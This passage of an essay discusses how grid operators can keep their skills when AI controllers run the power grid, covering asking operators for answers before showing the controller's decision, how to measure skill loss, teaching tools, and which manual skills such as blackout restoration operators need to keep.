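Companies will be tempted to schedule manual work for quiet mornings, when it is safest but operators learn the least from it. Manual work during a storm might need more operators than are on shift. Some tasks may soon be impossible to do by hand at any time, as the Nordic operators said of trading in 15-minute periods. A compromise would be to let the operator decide while the safety shield keeps blocking commands that would overload a line.

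### Answering before the machine does

A cheaper option is to ask operators what they would do before showing them the controller's decision. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which Budzyń and colleagues mention as a possible remedy for skill loss. Earlier experiments showed that cognitive forcing reduces reliance on wrong advice, but they did not show whether it preserves skill.

If an answer takes three minutes, answering questions about all five events takes 15 minutes a shift, which would be fine on a normal day but not in a storm. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because people still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Asking about one event per shift would take only three minutes and still give each operator 150 practice decisions a year.

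The answers would also supply the evidence that control rooms lack. To detect a fall from 90% to 80% correct, a company needs roughly 200 answers from before and 200 from after. Ten operators would produce 200 in about seven weeks, though collecting more would be wise because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

The company should score both the operator's answer and the controller's decision with a simulation that includes the loss of a line. If the software instead treats the controller's decision as correct, it will teach operators the controller's mistakes. For example, if the badly trained controller has left the town's plant off, an operator who correctly answers that it should run will be marked wrong.

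### Tools that teach

Mussi and colleagues, some of whom work for the grid companies RTE and TenneT, want AI systems to preserve people's skills. They propose "co-learning", in which operators and software continually learn from each other, but acknowledge that real examples are limited.

Studies of the endoscopy software give mixed evidence on whether people learn from a tool that points things out. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with such software later did better working independently than those who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six people, so individual talent could easily explain the difference. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced endoscopists improved while they had the software but kept no measurable benefit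 after it was removed. Neither tool was designed to teach, so a purpose-built one might do better.

Good teaching may also conflict with good display design. Bainbridge noted that people remember information better when they have had to work out its meaning, so a display that makes everything obvious may teach them less about the system. During a storm, the operator should get the obvious display, such as a table showing the flow after each line loss. In a training exercise, the same table could stay hidden until the operator has estimated the numbers. This would take some development work and might slightly frustrate operators.

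### Which skills can a company let go?

Keeping every old skill would be wasteful. None of the 16 pilots regularly practised navigating by radio beacons alone, which may have been a reasonable choice when the navigation computer rarely failed. Training time is limited, and operators will also have to learn how the controller works. If a dependable fallback can take over from the controller, operators may have little reason to practise doing the same job by hand.

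The argument is strongest for tasks that people could not perform in time. Even a well-practised operator could not switch reactors fast enough to stop a collapse like the one in Spain. Bainbridge accepted that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and added that if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

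It is weaker for events that unfold over minutes or hours. Suppose the controller hands back 15 events a year to each operator, and a fallback program solves 98% of them. Each operator then faces an unsolved event about once every three years. A company with 30 operators would still have nine a year, each handled by someone who had probably not dealt with one for years. This is why Bainbridge thought the most successful automation might require the most training.

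The 98% would also be hard to establish. A fallback that solves 98% of ordinary events may do much worse on events the controller couldn't handle, especially if both rely on the same data. The company would have to test the fallback on those events, and at 15 per operator, collecting enough of them would take time.

A company could reasonably let operators forget how to calculate the cheapest redispatch by hand. But operators still need to recognise that the town is exposed when its plant is off, because otherwise they can't tell whether the fallback is working. No one knows whether people can keep that judgement without regularly doing the calculation. The pilots who followed their automation closely seemed to keep a similar kind of judgement, but Casner and colleagues doubt that people can be made to pay close attention to a system that seldom fails.

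Restoring power after a blackout is the clearest example of a skill operators need to keep. A run in the Grid2Op simulator ends when the grid fails, so a controller trained there does not learn to restore power. Large blackouts are too rare for operators to learn restoration on the job, with or without a controller, so they have to practise it in a simulator.
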